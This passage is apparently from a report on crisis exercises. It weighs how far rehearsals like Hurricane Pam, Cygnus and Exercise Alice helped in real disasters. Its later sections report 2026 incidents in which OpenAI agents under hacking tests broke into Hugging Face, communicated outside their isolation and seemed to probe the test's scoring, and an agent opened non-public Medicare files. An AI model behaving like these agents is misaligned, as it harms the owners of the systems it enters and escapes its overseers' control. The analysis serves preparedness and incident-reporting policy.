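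The test would need many more people than usually play in a single game. Suppose that 50 per cent of officials choose well after a briefing and 70 per cent after a game. With 12 officials in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 12), or about 20 percentage points, which is as large as the effect. With 100 in each group it falls to about 7 points, small enough for the organisers to detect the effect fairly reliably. RAND has already put 119 players through a single scenario, so a test of this size is feasible if several ministries take part. The officials would have to make their final decisions alone, though, because people at the same table influence one another and would no longer count as separate cases.

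## Did rehearsal help when the real crisis came?

Disasters sometimes allow a test of rehearsal that researchers could not arrange themselves. Officials practise for a hurricane or a pandemic, a real one arrives, and investigators then examine the officials' records. There is no control group, but the records often show what the planners foresaw, what they fixed after the exercise and what they missed.

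### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met for eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an invented storm called Hurricane Pam. A contractor, IEM, had calculated what a slow, strong hurricane would do to New Orleans, a low-lying city that depends on levees to keep water out. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, her testimony to the US Senate as IEM's president, set the projections beside the results known by that January:

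| | Projected for Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,000 | 881,000 |
| Buildings destroyed | 234,000 | 250,000 homes |
| Hospitals affected | 15% across 13 parishes | All those in New Orleans |
| People who left before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
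| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with more than 3,000 people missing |

Most of the physical projections were close, but the projected death toll was far too high, and the larger evacuation explains only part of the error. In the Pam projection, about 1.2 million of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists stayed, and 5% of them died. At that rate, Katrina would have killed between 10,000 and 19,000 of the 190,000 to 380,000 people who stayed. The real toll was much lower, even if everyone missing had died. Katrina moved faster than the imagined storm, and slower hurricanes produce a higher storm surge. Rescuers may also have done better than IEM assumed.

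The difference between 61,290 and 1,100 therefore does not measure the lives the exercise saved. Beriwal credits much of the evacuation to accurate weather forecasts and good media coverage. She adds that officials "surely" acted in light of Pam's projected deaths, but she gives no direct evidence, and her company ran the exercise.

### The missing buses

Pam's planners knew that many people in New Orleans had no transport. *Hurricane Pam* (2006), a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, shows how little they managed to do about it. Louisiana first asked FEMA, the federal disaster agency, for planning money in August 2000, but didn't get funding for the exercise until 2004. FEMA then found the proposal too expensive, and state officials cut 6 of its 14 topics, including evacuation before landfall.

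Accounts differ on the reason for this cut. Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins blamed the reduced budget, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). She said it had also led planners to simulate a less severe storm and drop the levee breach they had originally intended to include, a failure that later occurred in Katrina.

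FEMA postponed a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Planners did not discuss transport in detail until late July 2005, when they judged that work on it was less than 10 per cent complete. They proposed having 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. A FEMA official had suggested 5,000 buses a day to move 75,000 people, a ratio at which 600 buses would move only 9,000. New Orleans had reserved local buses but did not have enough qualified drivers.

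IEM delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina made landfall. No level of government had arranged the buses.

### What Pam improved

The rescue is the best evidence that the rehearsal helped. Workshop participants had devised a "lily pad" method, in which boats and helicopters would take people to the nearest high ground and go straight back for more. Other teams would move the survivors to large medical centres for screening and treatment. Rescue crews used this method in Katrina and saved thousands of people. According to Beriwal, almost 100,000 people passed through two of the medical centres.

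Investigators could trace these ideas from the workshops into the response. FEMA staff made copies of the draft plan as the storm approached, and the night shift at the national coordination centre searched it for federal tasks that nobody had started. FEMA also placed IEM employees in the emergency centres to remind officials what they had agreed. These actions are stronger evidence that the exercise helped than a participant's later statement that it was useful.

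But the second half of the lily-pad method depended on ground transport. Rescuers left many people on dry land with no food or water, and some waited days for a vehicle. Planners had foreseen that hospital generators would fail, but they had not worked out how to evacuate the patients. The Senate committee concluded that Pam had improved the response, and that the response could have been far better if the planners had finished earlier.

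### Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people from Britain's national and devolved governments, health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Official figures put British deaths involving Covid-19 at more than 225,000 by June 2023, although that is not quite the same measure as excess deaths.

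Participants found that hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. The exercise report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that three years later the country was still ill prepared.

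Ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017. They agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics and look at more radical ways to slow a virus. The exercise's main conclusion does not appear in the minutes. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then left all three ideas out of its work plan.

The board planned useful work on hospital care, staff absences and emergency legislation, and in April 2018 two ministers reported that it had achieved a lot. But the health department had given it too few staff and too little money. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

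Even if the board had finished its work, Britain would still have "prepared for the wrong pandemic", in Hallett's words. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

Influenza was a reasonable first priority, because it was the most serious pandemic threat that scientists could predict. But planners treated the type of pathogen as if it were settled. The inquiry lists 11 major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, of which influenza caused five, and possibly a sixth. Of the five that began after 2000, influenza caused only the 2009 swine flu. The others were Ebola and three coronavirus diseases, SARS, MERS and Covid-19. SARS, MERS and Ebola spread much less widely than pandemic influenza, so these counts are not odds for the next pandemic. They do show that the type of pathogen was a critical uncertainty and not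 a predetermined element, because the outbreak that would start the next pandemic had not yet happened and planners could not rule out pathogens other than influenza.

The focus on influenza affected what people practised. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated outbreak, too late for participants to practise stopping the virus early. Before 2020, no British exercise had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown, so the government had to invent those policies during the emergency.

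In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services also rehearsed for influenza, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, a pandemic began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report on the exercise, which the *New York Times* published in March 2020, described confusion about which agencies were responsible for what, and doubts about whether the country could make enough protective equipment. Both problems returned with Covid-19. An exercise on the wrong virus can reveal weaknesses that would matter in any pandemic, but it is less likely to reveal the need for a measure that planners do not expect to use.

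### The coronavirus exercise

Britain had rehearsed for coronaviruses. The inquiry's timeline of 13 key exercises between 2003 and 2018 includes six on influenza and five on SARS or MERS. The scenario in all five coronavirus exercises was an outbreak smaller than a pandemic.

One of them, Exercise Alice, took place in London in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus. In the scenario, three patients arrived with symptoms of MERS, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's outbreak of the previous year, when the country had quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary and whether hotels could house people, and drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing.

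Nobody assigned the actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some of them but never produced the briefing on South Korea or the plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have let it start building a testing system earlier.

No one at the department or at Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together, either. Alice had dealt with isolating people infected with a dangerous new virus, and Cygnus with an illness that reached half the population. According to Hallett, officials never asked how they would slow a dangerous new virus that could spread that widely.

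South Korea and Taiwan had learned from real outbreaks. After MERS, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected cases of Covid-19 in January 2020 and isolated carriers rapidly. Taiwan had drawn similar lessons from SARS. These countries also differed from Britain in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much experience helped. But it shows that the measures discussed at Alice were practical, at least for governments that had prepared them.

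Another British exercise led to more action. In March 2015, hospitals and health agencies tested whether four specialist centres could cope with Ebola. Each was confident of treating one patient, but several at once would have caused serious problems. Shortly afterwards, the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases and later commissioned four centres for airborne ones. Hallett calls the programme a notable success in preparing for a small outbreak. The new centres routinely provided two beds each, so they could make little difference in a pandemic.

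### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller than any of these disasters, but they raised some of the questions that players had faced in crisis games.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that agents it was testing for hacking ability had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI later described this finding in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

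In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players did not learn that AI agents were responsible until a week into the story. In July, OpenAI reached its finding about a week after the attack ended. The exercise's delay was therefore realistic, though far less was at stake in the real attack.

The real attackers were also easier to study than the exercise's rogue AI. After the July attack, METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

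This suggests an addition to the plans that players in the RAND games wanted. As soon as a government learns of an attack that AI agents might have carried out, it could require every large developer to check what its own agents were doing at the time. Developers could perhaps answer within hours, long before intelligence agencies could rule out a foreign state. The check would not help if criminals were running an open model on their own computers, and a developer might miss its agents' activity or hide it. But the check would take little work, and if it identified a test as the source, the government could avoid preparing to retaliate against the wrong country.

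### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The two incidents followed different courses:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI identified its agents' involvement | 20 July | August |
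| Others learned of the breach | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. | OpenAI told the government on 10 September. |

OpenAI notified the government in June, between 72 and 101 days after the agent opened the files, depending on the exact day. The company did not know what had happened for at least the first month, and once it knew, it took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government.

Each delay needs a different remedy. If a law had required developers to report such an incident within three days of discovering it, Australia would have heard by 3 September at the latest, and perhaps in early August. The law would not have shortened the earlier delay, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. Shortening that delay would require developers to monitor their agents more closely, or the portal's operators to detect intruders themselves.

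Players in RAND's crisis games also depended on developers for information, but those games open with a briefing, so players know from the start that something has happened. In the Medicare case, the most important decisions came before any briefing, when OpenAI had to recognise the incident and decide whom to tell. A game could rehearse this by giving the first message to players acting as the developer's staff and telling the government players nothing until the developer contacts them. The designers could then measure how long notification took and record what delayed it, such as a lawyer's advice or uncertainty about which agency to call.

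### What companies and governments rehearse

Axios reported in October 2026, in an article that Ya Libnan republished, that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI incident. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

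The planning includes worst-case scenarios but concentrates on educating members of Congress. Company executives do not expect new regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Like Shell when it warned governments about oil, they have an interest in the outcome. Their planning prepares for the political consequences of an attack, but it would not help anyone identify the agents responsible or restore a hospital's electricity.

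OpenAI says it also holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios. "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable," a spokesperson told Axios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. It is unclear from the statement whether staff practise notifying a victim or a foreign government, or what the company has changed because of the exercises. Anthropic declined to comment to Axios.

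The American government began rehearsing before the 2026 incidents. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held in 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through how they would share information after an incident involving an AI-enabled system. The exercise contributed to a guide on how companies and governments should work together in such cases.

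A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system, but in the summer of 2026 the intruders were AI agents. Much of the preparation could still apply, because companies and officials need to know whom to call in either case. But a plan written for a hacked AI system may assume that its developer is a victim who would readily ask for help, whereas a developer whose own agents have broken into someone else's computers has more to lose by reporting it.

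### Why later events are a poor judge

After a disaster, people look for the exercise that most resembled it. If a government runs 13 exercises, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of closely resembling the next crisis, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75 per cent. One close match is therefore weak evidence that the planners had unusual foresight. A fairer assessment would include the exercises about events that never happened.

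Officials' memories are selective too. Participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu instead of consulting their plans. Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness to the Covid-19 inquiry, blamed "selective official memory capture" for the failure to act on known weaknesses. Better records would help, but many exercise reports remain confidential or reach only a few people. The association that represents local councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022.

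Publication also lets outsiders notice what the organisers overlooked. The inquiry asked two specialists in health inequality to examine material from 12 exercises, and they found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. Outsiders can't review AI companies' exercises in this way while the companies keep the reports private.

Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, and keep them all in one online archive. Companies could follow the same timetable but withhold technical details that would help attackers. Investigators could then see which recommendations an organisation had carried out before a crisis. Without that information, they may blame a good exercise for a later failure. Participants in Exercise Alice, for instance, identified the need for a quarantine plan, but officials failed to write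 one.

Evidence of crises that preparation prevented is the hardest to find. Suppose 20 cities rehearse for floods and later flood. In 16 of them, the evacuation buses arrive, few people die, and the flood is soon forgotten. In the other four, the plans fail and each city holds an inquiry. Someone who reads only the inquiries will find four rehearsals followed by four disasters, although rehearsal may have worked well in most of the cities. But the 16 successes wouldn't prove that rehearsal worked, because those floods might have been milder.

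Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. Before an exercise, an AI developer could record how its staff would handle an agent that entered someone else's system, including whom they would tell and how quickly, and then record the revised plan afterwards. When an agent next did something similar, investigators could check which plan the staff followed and whether they notified the victim sooner than in previous cases.
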